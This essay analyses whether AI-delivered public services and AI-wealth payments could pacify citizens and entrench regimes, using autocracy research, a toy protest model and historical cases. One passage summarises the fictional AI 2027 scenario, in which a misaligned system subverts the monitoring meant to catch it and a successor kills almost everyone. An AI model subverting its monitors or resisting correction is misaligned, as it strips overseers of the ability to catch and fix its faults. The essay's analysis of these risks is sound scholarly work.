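# AI-Delivered Public Services as Instruments of Pacification and Regime Entrenchment

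## What the worry is, step by step

AI-delivered public services are goods and services that a government or company supplies to a whole population using artificial intelligence. They include chatbots that answer tax questions, software that decides welfare claims and free personal assistants. Some proposals add regular payments from the wealth that AI creates. Supporters expect cheaper and faster help for more people. Critics fear that people who live well on what a government or company gives them may stop opposing it, and that its faults may then go uncorrected.

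The worry has precedents older than software. When Elon Musk called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", the blogger Ian Betteridge compared the idea to the free grain that Roman emperors gave the urban poor. Betteridge says that large estates worked by slaves had already taken over small farmers' land, and that the grain managed the consequences without reversing them, while making the poor dependent and politically quiet. The analogy isn't evidence about AI, but it contains most of the argument.

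A *provider* is the state or firm that supplies a benefit and can change or withdraw it. A *recipient* is a person who receives it. The worry then runs as follows:

1. A provider uses AI to supply goods that recipients value.
2. Recipients become less willing, or less able, to oppose the provider.
3. The provider's position hardens.
4. Faults in the provider, or in its AI system, go uncorrected.

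*Quiescence* is the absence of organised opposition, whether because of contentment, fear or dependence. *Pacification* means deliberately producing quiescence, here by providing goods and services. *Entrenchment* means that a regime, a firm's position or an AI system becomes harder to remove. *Correction* means changing, restricting, replacing or shutting down an AI system after someone finds a fault. The fault may be that the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers, its users or the public did not intend and would reject.

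AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, depicts the whole chain. In one of its endings, a misaligned system called Agent-5 advises the American government, and officials who talk to it for hours a day dread losing it. After its public release, people lose their jobs, but the transition goes so smoothly and politicians become so generous that the workers are happy to leave. Later they live on a luxurious basic income. Trust grows with each week that nothing goes wrong, until a successor system kills almost everyone in 2030.

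Public gratitude contributes surprisingly little to the loss of human control in this scenario. Humans probably lose their last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, and the generosity towards the public begins in 2028. By then Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring that should have caught it, and fear of losing a race with China has kept its overseers from stopping. The officials' attachment develops earlier than the public's gratitude and matters more to the outcome.

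### Where the chain can break

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. If each of the four steps held in 70% of the cases where the earlier steps held, all four would hold in about a quarter of cases.

The worry may already fail at the step where AI services supply goods that citizens value. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes chatbots as the front line of many e-government platforms, where they handle questions about taxes, benefits, health and visas, but adds that systematic assessments of their impact remain scarce. The wide deployment of AI services, including these chatbots and South Korea's free assistant for the general public, does not show that citizens would miss them.

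People can also value a service while opposing whoever supplies it. Someone who files a tax return through a government chatbot may still vote against the government. The service may even help the opposition, since an assistant that explains a benefits rule can also explain how to appeal against a decision or organise a lawful march. Even if the public is content, generals or party rivals can still remove a ruler.

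The next step is from a hardened position to uncorrected faults, and arguments about power often skip it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that an argument must also explain why the available means of correction fail. A secure provider may have good reason to repair its own system, since a government that expects to rule for twenty years gains nothing from software that miscalculates pensions.

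Correction worked in Amsterdam. The city built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, but its developers found in testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The city dismantled it after a series of bias audits, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) recounts. This was an easy case, because hardly any claimant would miss a fraud detector, while the worry concerns services that people would fight to keep.

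### The three pillars of autocratic stability

In *The three pillars of stability*, the political scientist Johannes Gerschewski (2013) asked why some autocracies last. His answer provides terms for the middle of the chain. Ordinary citizens can bring an autocracy down by revolting, opponents by organising, and members of the elite by breaking away. *Legitimation* wins the citizens' support, or at least their toleration, *repression* contains the opposition, and *co-optation* ties generals, business leaders and other powerful people to the ruler.

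Services for a whole population fall mainly under legitimation. Gerschewski distinguishes *specific support* from *diffuse support*. Citizens give specific support in return for things they demanded, such as growth, public order or social security. Diffuse support rests on what the regime stands for, such as an ideology, a religion, the nation or a charismatic leader. A useful assistant would bring the regime specific support.

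It could serve the other pillars too. Gerschewski counts the denial of jobs and schooling as low-intensity repression, and cutting a dissident off from an assistant that everyone needs would also qualify. That would be *targeted repression*, meaning coercion of identified opponents rather than the population at large. The contract to build the assistant could reward a loyal businessman, which is co-optation in Gerschewski's narrow sense. He applies the term only to elites and classes mass benefits as specific support. A broader sense suits AI services better, in which *co-optation* means giving people benefits so that they support a ruler or refrain from opposing one.

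The pillars work in combination. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski describes an over-politicizing regime, which mobilises its people against an enemy, and a de-politicizing regime, which wants them passive and keeps them satisfied with order and material well-being. The 2013 article pairs the de-politicizing pattern with softer repression and informal patronage, and connects it to research on the *rentier state*, a state funded mainly by sources such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. Much of the worry about AI services is that AI could finance or deliver this old bargain on a new scale.

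The old bargain of economic performance for political acquiescence has often broken down. In the 1970s, East Germany's rulers came under pressure to deliver results instead of utopian promises, and could not. In Tunisia and Egypt, disillusioned citizens abandoned an unspoken contract under which they had accepted the regime in return for tolerable economic performance. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, won votes for decades because of economic growth, until a younger generation that had never known the stable years voted it out in 2000. Gerschewski offers these cases as illustrations and says that systematic evidence was still missing. Still, they suggest that a regime that relies on performance for support has to keep performing.

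Gerschewski compares such a regime to a plate spinner, whose plates fall when the spinning stops. Some institutions sustain themselves because high set-up costs, learning and network effects make every alternative harder to switch to, but he considers these much rarer. It matters a good deal which kind an AI service would be. A monthly cheque seems to need continual effort, like the spinning plates. An AI assistant may be closer to the self-sustaining kind once it has learned its user's affairs and public offices have rebuilt their procedures around it.

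Protest counts are a poor measure of consent because people who fear the police also stay at home. Gerschewski says researchers must account for repression before they treat a lack of protest as support. He is sympathetic to the idea that democracies also need some version of all three pillars, but thinks that extending his framework to them would take further theory and perhaps different concepts, especially in place of repression.

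### Why provision has had less attention

Most writing on AI and authoritarian rule concerns surveillance and propaganda, which are forms of repression and information control. A recent study by Sania and colleagues, for example, follows six systems from conception to current use: American licence-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, SlimmeCheck, the Israeli military's target-identification system Lavender, a policing platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. The study included only systems that counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, which excluded any popular service that did none of these things, however much loyalty it earned.

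Moscow introduced Sfera as a modernisation that would speed up payment. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and people with a record of protest reported being arrested pre-emptively ahead of large holidays. The study was not designed to test whether passengers also grew more tolerant of the government because they liked the convenience.

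The emphasis on coercion is reasonable if coercion is what AI changes most. If AI makes policing cheap enough, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests it could, a state might have little need to placate people with public services.

### A regime, a firm or an AI system

"Entrenchment" can refer to a regime, an AI supplier or a particular model, and one can be replaced while another stays in place. An election may replace a government while the ministries keep the same AI supplier. A ministry may drop its supplier while the regime stays in power. A firm may retire one model, release another and keep every customer.

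*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but that control is not always zero-sum and several parties can lose it together. A government that stays popular through an AI system it no longer understands would gain control over its citizens while losing control of the system. Software may also do exactly what a regime wants. The fault then lies with the regime, and alignment research would not remove it.

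For firms, the same paper cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one provider's failure could hit many companies at once. This concentration becomes entrenchment only if customers cannot easily switch providers, and with three large suppliers many of them can.

The most speculative of these possibilities is that the AI system itself becomes entrenched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the phrase "irreversible entanglement" for a future in which nobody can separate infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take back control. This would happen through many small decisions, each sensible because it saved time or money.

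A survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave respondents a small hypothetical version of this. A welfare agency hands every application to an AI system and lays off many officials. The system then makes systematic errors with self-employed applicants whose income is irregular, and no one left at the agency can find the cause. *Dependence* is the loss a recipient would suffer if a service stopped, given the available substitutes. In this case, the agency depends on its software at least as much as claimants depend on the agency.

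### Telling pacification from ordinary good government

Governments exist partly to supply useful things, and voters rightly reward the ones that do it well, so a test that condemned every popular service would also condemn democratic politics. The United States Supreme Court held in 1982 that a candidate's open promise of material benefits to broad groups is not vote buying, a ruling that Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2012) discuss in *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism*.

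Stokes and colleagues sort political benefits by whether the rules are public, whether those rules actually decide who gets what, and whether a person's benefit depends on how they vote. When it does, people vote out of fear of punishment as well as goodwill. Extending this concern to AI services means asking whether the provider can withhold the benefit from critics, whether recipients can leave, and whether they can still remove the provider.

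A *conditional benefit* is one that a provider can withhold from a person for political behaviour, whether or not a rule says so. A *universal benefit* goes to everyone in a broad class, and the provider cannot withhold it from a person on those grounds. Non-political requirements do not make a benefit conditional in this sense. Mexico's Progresa programme was universal even though it paid cash to poor mothers on condition that their children attended school and had medical check-ups, because the formula was public and audits found that the actual recipients closely matched it. The questions measure a provider's hold over people, not its motives, and a provider with a strong hold may never use it.

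A statutory pension does well on the most important questions. A retired critic who meets the age and contribution rules gets the same money as a retired loyalist, and can go to court if it stops. Leaving is hard because nobody can take thirty years of contributions to a rival scheme, but in a democracy voters can remove the government and keep the pension. The law also eases the *commitment problem*, a ruler's difficulty in convincing people that he will provide promised benefits once the threat of revolt has passed. Under a dictator the same pension would protect people less, since courts may not enforce it and voters cannot remove him.

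Food parcels from a political party are a different case. In the Argentine emergency food programme that Stokes and colleagues describe, townspeople queued at a social worker's door to get onto a list, and the mayor's office repeatedly changed the list in ways that would win votes. The political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found such meddling in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied. The party can take a critic off the list, and a hungry family has few other places to get food. But the mayor can still lose an election, so parcels of this kind more often give the party an advantage than permanent rule.

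A government can withhold benefits without singling out individuals. Singapore's government gave housing improvements first to constituencies that had voted for the ruling party, so residents of opposition constituencies lost out even if they had supported the party. Officials did not need to know how any individual voted. The question about critics therefore has to cover districts and groups too.

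Suppose a state offers everyone a free AI assistant and each person logs in with a national identity number. It is technically easy for the operator to suspend one account, slow it down or give it worse answers, and the user may mistake worse answers for an ordinary fault. Critics' safety depends on the law and on outsiders with the power to inspect the system. Users can easily leave if they only want help with homework or recipes, because a commercial assistant will do. Leaving is close to impossible if the state's assistant becomes the only way to claim a benefit or book a hospital appointment. Whether people can remove the government that runs the assistant depends on the regime. Voters in a democracy can, but the next government inherits the contract, the records and a public that expects the service to keep working.

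## How a benefit can buy acquiescence

Most formal research on how rulers trade benefits for political quiet is about dictatorships. It calls this trade the *authoritarian bargain*, in which citizens give up political rights in return for economic security. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2007) models it as a repeated game between a ruler and a typical citizen. The ruler can offer economic benefits, which use up money he could have kept, or a partial opening of politics, which gives his opponents room to organise. The citizen then acquiesces or rebels.

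By this logic, a ruler who runs short of money should offer fewer benefits and more rights, while a ruler who faces strong opposition should do the reverse. Desai and colleagues tested the model on more than 45 non-democratic states between 1984 and 1999 and found general support for it, although the bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships. Their formula for a citizen's satisfaction multiplies benefits by rights. If the two have equal weight, a ruler who halves people's rights has to double their benefits to keep them equally satisfied. No benefit makes up for having no rights at all, but that follows from an assumption about what people want, and a different formula would let a ruler replace rights with benefits entirely.

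### Why present generosity may not be enough

No court can make a dictator keep a promise to provide benefits in exchange for acquiescence. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) makes this problem central to its explanation of why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote instead of money.

In their model, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority could overthrow it. In quiet periods a revolt would destroy everything worth taking, so the poor don't revolt and the elite pay them nothing. Occasionally revolt becomes worthwhile, often because of a war or a slump. The elite can then tax themselves and share the proceeds, or they can extend the vote permanently. The poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, which is the commitment problem.

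Suppose a worker earns 10 a year, the highest tax the elite can collect would fund a payment of 5 to him, and a revolution would give him 12 a year permanently. If the elite paid him every year, he would have 15 and would not revolt. But it pays only in years when revolt is possible. If that is one year in five, he can expect 15 now and an average of 11 a year afterwards. If he values each year at 90% of the year before, his wages and the payments are worth 114 to him in total and the revolution is worth 120, so he revolts. With these numbers, payments alone prevent a revolt only if the threat recurs in at least one year in three.

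The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor majority set taxes in quiet years too. The calculation assumes that the elite never intends to share power. Workers who expected to win the vote at the next crisis might accept a smaller payment and wait. Acemoglu and Robinson later posted *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), but the calculation above doesn't depend on the full solution of their model.

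The theory implies that a well-organised working class may get money instead of power, because the constant threat it poses makes promises of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck while its parliament still could not appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927.

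The statistical evidence for this family of theories is weaker. When repression is included, Acemoglu and Robinson's approach implies that dictatorships democratise mostly at middling levels of inequality. A rival theory by the political scientist Carles Boix implies that democratisation becomes steadily less likely as inequality rises. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, reports that Houle found little support for either pattern. The commitment problem could still be real, since it does not depend on inequality having either of these exact effects.

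A single transfer can have lasting effects if recipients can build on it. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared communist unrest, and neither country became democratic until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the reforms let poor families accumulate wealth, which kept inequality from growing and made later unrest easier to contain.

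A share in AI wealth would resemble land if people owned it outright and could sell it. If a minister could cancel it, it would be more like the payments in bad years, and people would have reason to wonder how long it would last. Pension laws are one attempt to make such promises harder to break. The choice is awkward for a ruler because people would have more reason to trust a share he couldn't take back, but he couldn't use the threat of losing it to control them.

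### Public goods or private rewards

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot target transfers at particular people. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) object that this rules out buying off only some of the poor, or the revolutionaries themselves. Their alternative builds on selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

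A leader can provide public goods, which benefit everybody, or private goods, which go only to his coalition, the supporters he depends on. The better choice depends on the coalition's size. A ruler with a million to spend can give 1,000 officers 1,000 each. If he depends on a million supporters, each would get only 1, so he would do better to spend the money on clean water. The theory predicts private rewards where coalitions are small and effective public policy where they are large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found a similar pattern within Tanzania. Districts with smaller coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more homes with electricity.

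Private rewards also make supporters afraid to change sides. A challenger can promise an officer a fortune for defecting, but can't guarantee him a place in the new regime once it has settled in. If the new ruler will pick 1,000 people from a selectorate of a million, the officer's odds are poor. This fear produces what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a loyalty norm, which lets the ruler spend less to keep his supporters.

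The 2008 article adds the threat of revolution. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise. If a ruler provides few of them, citizens are unhappy but can't coordinate. If he provides many, they could rebel but have little reason to. The risk of revolt is greatest between these two levels, and a ruler there can reduce it by providing either more or less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that threatened governments with plenty of oil revenue or foreign aid tended to cut these goods and become more authoritarian, while those without such income tended to expand them and democratise.

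An AI assistant has features of both a public good and a private reward. Once built, it can serve another million people relatively cheaply, but the operator can also take it away from one person. In principle, a ruler could therefore make a whole population afraid of losing access, as those 1,000 officers are afraid of losing their places. The ruler would also have to decide how much the assistant should help people find out what the government is doing and contact one another. The theory predicts that a ruler with a small coalition and a large unearned income would remove those functions and keep others, such as homework help.

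### Loyalty and repression

Threats can also secure some acquiescence, but a ruler who relies on them cannot tell admiration from fear. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the argument that repression makes an autocrat less secure because it hides discontent.

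Usage figures for a state assistant would be almost as poor a guide to loyalty as the applause at Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979. He read out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a meeting of Iraq's leading officials, and guards escorted them out. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recount that the remaining officials cheered him vigorously once they realised they had survived.

Wintrobe (2001) argues in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* that repression alone leaves a dictator insecure, so successful dictators also win the loyalty of at least some groups. Loyalty and repression are partly substitutes, because a ruler with more support needs fewer police to keep the same amount of power. A dictator can spend money on either, as in a model by Capéau where he sets the price that farmers receive for an export crop. Paying them more buys their loyalty but leaves him less to spend on repression.

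A popular AI service that wins a ruler loyalty could lead him to relax repression or to increase it, depending on what he wants from power. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A tinpot wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts and uses only as much power as he needs to keep them, while a totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. When the economy improves and loyalty rises, the tinpot can relax repression, but the totalitarian increases it because loyal people will put up with more.

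The theory also implies that a ruler who wants to survive should not let benefits and threats fall together. *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's book, relays his argument that the Shah of Iran made a tinpot's classic error. The Shah lost loyalty as economic conditions worsened, and he relaxed repression when, under the theory, he needed more of it to survive.

### The price of one person's quiet

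A simple model can combine these ideas. It is illustrative, because it reduces politics to one person deciding whether to join a protest and nobody has measured its quantities.

She would gain *g* from joining, which covers both the satisfaction of acting on her beliefs and whatever change she hopes to bring about. The punishment she can expect costs her *c*. A provider gives her a benefit that is worth *b* to her. The benefit makes her more content, which lowers *g* by *a* times *b*. She may also lose it if she protests, and the chance of that is *q*. She stays quiet if what remains of her gain is no larger than what she risks:

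*g* − *ab* ≤ *c* + *qb*

Solving for *b* gives the smallest benefit that keeps her at home:

*b* ≥ (*g* − *c*) / (*q* + *a*)

Let *g* be 100, *c* be 40 and *a* be 0.2. Fear of punishment offsets 40 of the 100 she would gain, and the benefit must offset the other 60. Suppose each unit of value costs the provider 0.8 to supply without AI and 0.05 with it.

| Chance of losing the benefit (*q*) | Benefit needed | Cost per person without AI | Cost per person with AI |
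|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 240 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 96 | 6 |
| 0.9 | about 55 | about 44 | about 2.7 |

The top row shows a universal benefit, which works only by making her content. A conditional benefit also deters her because she risks losing it, so a much smaller one is enough. Research on China's minimum-income programme, Dibao, suggests that a benefit may carry this risk even without a written rule.

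If people enjoy a service but feel no better about politics, a universal benefit wins almost no acquiescence. When *a* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the universal benefit she requires rises from 300 to 3,000. At *q* = 0.9, the required benefit rises only from about 55 to about 65. The argument that free AI services will pacify a population without threatening anyone therefore depends heavily on *a*.

AI could lower the price by making the benefit cheaper to supply and by helping the provider identify protesters, which raises *q*. Together these changes reduce the cost per person from 96 to about 2.7. With these numbers, most of the saving comes from cheaper supply, which alone would reduce the cost to 6, while better identification alone would reduce it only to about 44. Even a universal benefit costs 15 with AI, far less than the conditional benefit costs without it, so a ruler with very cheap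 services might not bother to attach conditions.

The figure of 0.05 is plausible for advice, translation or tutoring, but not for rent or cash, since a cheque for 120 costs the state 120. AI could help a state afford bigger cheques by making it richer, but each unit of cash would cost as much as before.

Cheap supply also weakens the state's threat to withdraw the assistant, because if the state can offer one for almost nothing, so can many others. Suppose the state's assistant is worth 120 to our protester and a commercial one available to her is worth 100. Her dependence on the state's assistant is then only 20. At *q* = 0.3, the threat of losing it carries an expected loss of 6 instead of 36, so she joins the protest. To restore the threat, the state has to block the alternatives or make its own assistant the only route to other public services.

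The formula also includes punishment, which can substitute for benefits, as Wintrobe argued. At *q* = 0.3, raising *c* by 10 reduces the benefit needed by 20. That saves the ruler 16 per person without AI but only 1 with it. If AI made benefits cheaper and changed nothing else, rulers would have less financial reason to repress people.

But AI would probably make repression easier as well. The example holds *c* at 40 while the chance of identification rises, which overstates the case for benefits. A state that can identify a protester to cancel her benefit can usually also arrest her. If *c* is 40 because she has a 30% chance of a punishment worth about 133, then raising that chance to 90% increases *c* to 120, which is more than the 100 she would gain. Once *c* reaches *g*, the provider can deter her without any benefit. This resembles the political scientist Xu Xu's theory that digital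 surveillance leads dictators to replace broad benefits with targeted repression.

The commitment problem also affects the value of *b*, which depends partly on whether she expects the benefit to last. She values a benefit that has arrived for twenty years more than the same benefit announced last week, during a wave of strikes. If she thinks the new one will probably disappear by spring, she will not give up much to keep it.

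### What the model leaves out

Benefits can also make people angrier. Someone may see a free assistant as a bribe, or learn that loyal districts have a better one. The value of *a* in the formula then becomes negative. If it falls to −0.1, a universal benefit of any size makes her more eager to protest, and the conditional benefit needed to deter her at *q* = 0.3 rises from 120 to 300. Taking a benefit away from one protester may also lead relatives to protest who would otherwise have stayed at home.

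Expectations also rise, whereas the formula treats a benefit as equally satisfying every year. If people compare what they have with what they had last year, their contentment fades when the benefit stops growing, and a cut may leave them angrier than if they had never received it. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models citizens who can't directly observe whether a dictator is competent, so they infer it partly from their living standards. A service that works well would then help him, while one that fails for a month would hurt him, especially if he had boasted about his AI services.

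Whether someone protests also depends on how many others do. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that each poor person might stay at home because she expects others to, but they set the problem aside. A crowd protects its members, since the police can't arrest everybody and officials may not dare to cancel 100,000 accounts. If a large crowd reduces *c* to 10 and *q* to 0.1, the benefit needed to keep someone at home rises from 120 to 300. A benefit that would keep every lone dissident at home can therefore fail suddenly once enough people are in the street. It can also work better than the formula implies if it deters the few who would have gone first and so stops a crowd from forming.

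Some people protest because they want respect, useful work or a say in how they live. A translator who has lost her profession to AI may find a free AI assistant insulting, and a larger allowance may not help. She also has less to lose by protesting once her job is gone. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolution is greatest when people have little to lose by it, as in a recession. When she was employed, a week of protest would have meant losing wages, but a universal cheque arrives anyway. Replacing wages with such cheques could therefore make her both more comfortable and freer to protest.

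The model also leaves out the people best placed to remove a dictator. According to Debs, members of a dictator's own government usually replace him. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) describes a commitment problem among these insiders, in which a dictator who cannot credibly promise not to abuse his allies is in permanent danger of being overthrown. Cheap public services might leave him more money for his generals. But if he pays for the services by cutting the generals' privileges, he may face a coup even if the public stays quiet.

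A successful service can also create a rival. In Debs's models, officials who run good policies can take credit for them and attract the support of an opposition. The dictator may respond by moving capable officials from post to post or by deliberately wasting resources. A dictator who feared the minister in charge of a popular AI assistant would have a similar reason to replace her with someone less able, even if the assistant got worse.

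## Whether benefits have reduced protest and won support

Governments have provided pensions, insurance, food and cash for well over a century, so researchers can compare what happened to governments that offered these benefits and those that didn't. Most of their studies count riots, votes or fallen regimes across whole countries, states or constituencies, and few examine how individuals decide whether to protest.

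### Pensions and the survival of dictatorships

In the widest comparison, *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) used records from 140 countries, going back to the 1880s, to study whether old-age pensions help autocracies last. Autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have a pension programme, but their programmes covered less of the population. Autocracies with pensions were less likely to break down than those without.

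Knutsen and Rasmussen explain this by treating an autocratic pension as a club good, which members share and outsiders can't have. The regime admits the groups it most needs, such as soldiers, officials or workers in important industries. A pension programme also eases the commitment problem, because it makes promises of future payments more believable than a one-off handout would. A railwayman who has contributed for twenty years has reason to worry whether a new regime would honour his contributions.

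The design of early pensions fits this account. Grünewald (2020), in *The authoritarian welfare state and the historical emergence of old-age pensions*, compared countries' first pension programmes. Democracies covered significantly more people, but non-democracies paid significantly more generous benefits to those they covered. Non-democracies were also more likely to choose social insurance, in which benefits usually depend on a record of contributions. Grünewald (2022), in *Power consolidation with welfare designs?*, argues that this design suits them because it ties citizens to the state and directs money to the groups the regime depends on to survive.

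The broadest evidence that welfare stabilises dictatorships concerns benefits that are fairly generous and go to a fairly narrow group. A free AI assistant for everyone would be close to the opposite. A share in AI wealth that grew with each year of approved employment would resemble those benefits more closely.

Dictatorships did not adopt pensions at random, so the link between pensions and regime survival is hard to interpret. A regime needs competent offices and reliable records to run a pension programme, and a regime that has them may last longer anyway, which would make pensions look more effective than they are. Fear of revolt could bias a simple comparison the other way, because governments that fear revolt also spend more. If the least stable regimes are the most generous, benefits will look less effective than they are. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) used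 representation at the 1919 meeting of the Communist International, the Moscow-led organisation for spreading revolution, to help measure how credible the threat of revolution was in each country. They found that states facing a greater threat expanded social policy further, and that some of the differences lasted for decades.

Regime breakdown also differs from protest. A pension that keeps army officers loyal can prevent a coup without improving the public's mood.

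Some elected governments now also seem to be using welfare to win loyalty. Aytekin (2026), in *Authoritarian Welfare States*, argues that right-wing governments with autocratic tendencies, including Erdoğan's in Turkey, have reshaped welfare for this purpose instead of simply cutting it. This argument is about the governments' aims, which they may not achieve.

### Riots and insurgency in India

India is a useful place to study unrest because riots are common there and its states spend different amounts on social services. Patricia Justino, a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, collected data on the 16 largest states from 1960 to 2011. Comparing states within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries, whose statistics may not measure the same things.

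In *Do Government Transfers Reduce Conflict?* (IDS, 2015), Justino reports that states which had spent more on social services later had significantly fewer riots. The effect took at least a year to appear, and current spending made no detectable difference. She found no evidence that using the police reduced unrest. Her earlier paper, *Carrot or stick?* (2011), was slightly more favourable to policing, describing it as at best a short-term strategy that might add to discontent later. The 2011 analysis also allowed for the possibility that unrest changes how much a state spends on transfers and police.

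Justino suggests that transfers may reduce rioting either by changing what people want, so that they no longer turn to violence over who gets what, or by giving them more to lose. Her data don't cleanly separate the two, though she thinks the reduction in riots came mostly through lower poverty. The effect of transfers on inequality was mixed.

Spending that takes a year to work is of little use against protests that have already begun. A government would have to start spending before it knew where unrest would come from.

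Fewer riots may not mean more acquiescence. Indian riots include fights between religious communities and between castes, as well as attacks on the authorities, and a family that has enough to eat may avoid rioting but still vote against the state government. The counts also come from official crime statistics, which depend on what the police choose to record. India is also a democracy, where people who dislike the government have other ways to oppose it.

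A closer test is whether benefits reduce armed rebellion against the state. India introduced its rural employment guarantee, which promises households paid work, in stages across districts. *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014) used this staged introduction to estimate the programme's effect on the Maoist insurgency. The programme caused a large long-run reduction in violence, with nearly all of the reduction in districts whose administrations could already run the programme properly. Promising work seems not to pacify people when the local office can't provide it, and a government chatbot that gives wrong answers probably wouldn't pacify them either.

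### What happens when governments cut spending

If benefits reduce protest, cutting them should increase it. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, tested this with data on 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They added up the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported in each country and year.

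In years when government spending rose, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents. Small cuts made no visible difference. The average was 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3% of national income, and about 4 when they reached 5% or more. Tax rises had little or no effect, even though they also take money from people.

Recessions could cause both the cuts and the anger, so Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for economic growth. After this adjustment, a cut of 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents a year per ten million people, roughly a fifth of the average. They also tried to isolate cuts that politicians had chosen for reasons unrelated to conditions at home. Governments tend to copy their neighbours, so what nearby countries did the year before partly predicts a country's own cuts. When Ponticelli and Voth used only the predicted part, the effect was about ten times as large,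 at 1.7 incidents per ten million people.

One reason for the gap may be that politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which makes the cuts that do happen look safer than cuts in general. Another is that neighbours' budgets predict a country's own budget only moderately well, so estimates based on them can be erratic. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

The evidence for autocracies is weak. Ponticelli and Voth found a clear link between cuts and unrest only in full democracies, and suggest that elsewhere governments may ban or violently suppress demonstrations, or the press may not report them. In a working-paper version, Ponticelli and Voth (2011) had reported that autocracies and democracies responded in broadly similar ways. The published estimate for less democratic countries is close to zero, but it is based on only 267 observations and is too imprecise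 to rule out an effect as large as the one in democracies. The group also includes every country that scored below the maximum for democracy, so the estimate is weak evidence about countries like Saudi Arabia.

Two other details of the study are relevant to AI services. The effect appeared mainly in countries with more telephones per person, where people could presumably organise more easily, although Ponticelli and Voth call this only suggestive. And in the two austerity plans they examined day by day, people protested well before the cuts could have affected them. In France in 1995, most of the strikes and marches came in the weeks just after prime minister Alain Juppé presented his plan to parliament. Italians protested in October and November 1994 against cuts to pensions and benefits that were due the following year. A provider that changes an online service without announcing it might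 avoid the protests that follow an announcement.

### Egypt in 1977 and the Gulf in 2011

Egypt's food subsidies are the standard example of a benefit that a government couldn't withdraw. In January 1977 President Anwar Sadat's government, under pressure from international lenders, announced cuts to subsidies on several basic foods. Riots broke out in Cairo, Alexandria and other cities the next day, and more than 70 people died. Sadat sent in the army and cancelled the cuts.

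Egyptians had come to regard subsidized food as something the state owed them rather than a reason to love Sadat, and they turned on his government when it broke what they saw as an agreement to provide it. Later governments reduced the cost of the bread subsidy more gradually, partly by making the loaf smaller. The operator of a free AI assistant can do something similar more easily, by moving users to a cheaper, less capable model without changing the interface.

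In 2011, after uprisings toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia announced two packages worth around $130 billion in total, including housing, public-sector pay and 60,000 interior ministry jobs. No mass uprising followed, but the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of repression. The government had also banned demonstrations and filled Riyadh with police for a planned day of protest on 11 March. It announced the larger package a week later, after the protest had failed to draw a crowd in the capital. The interior ministry jobs are also hard to classify, because they benefited the people hired while expanding the policing of everyone else.

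Bahrain's king offered each family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) days before protests planned for 14 February. The protests went ahead and grew, and the monarchy put them down with help from Saudi troops. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars (around $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Protesters stormed its parliament in November, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

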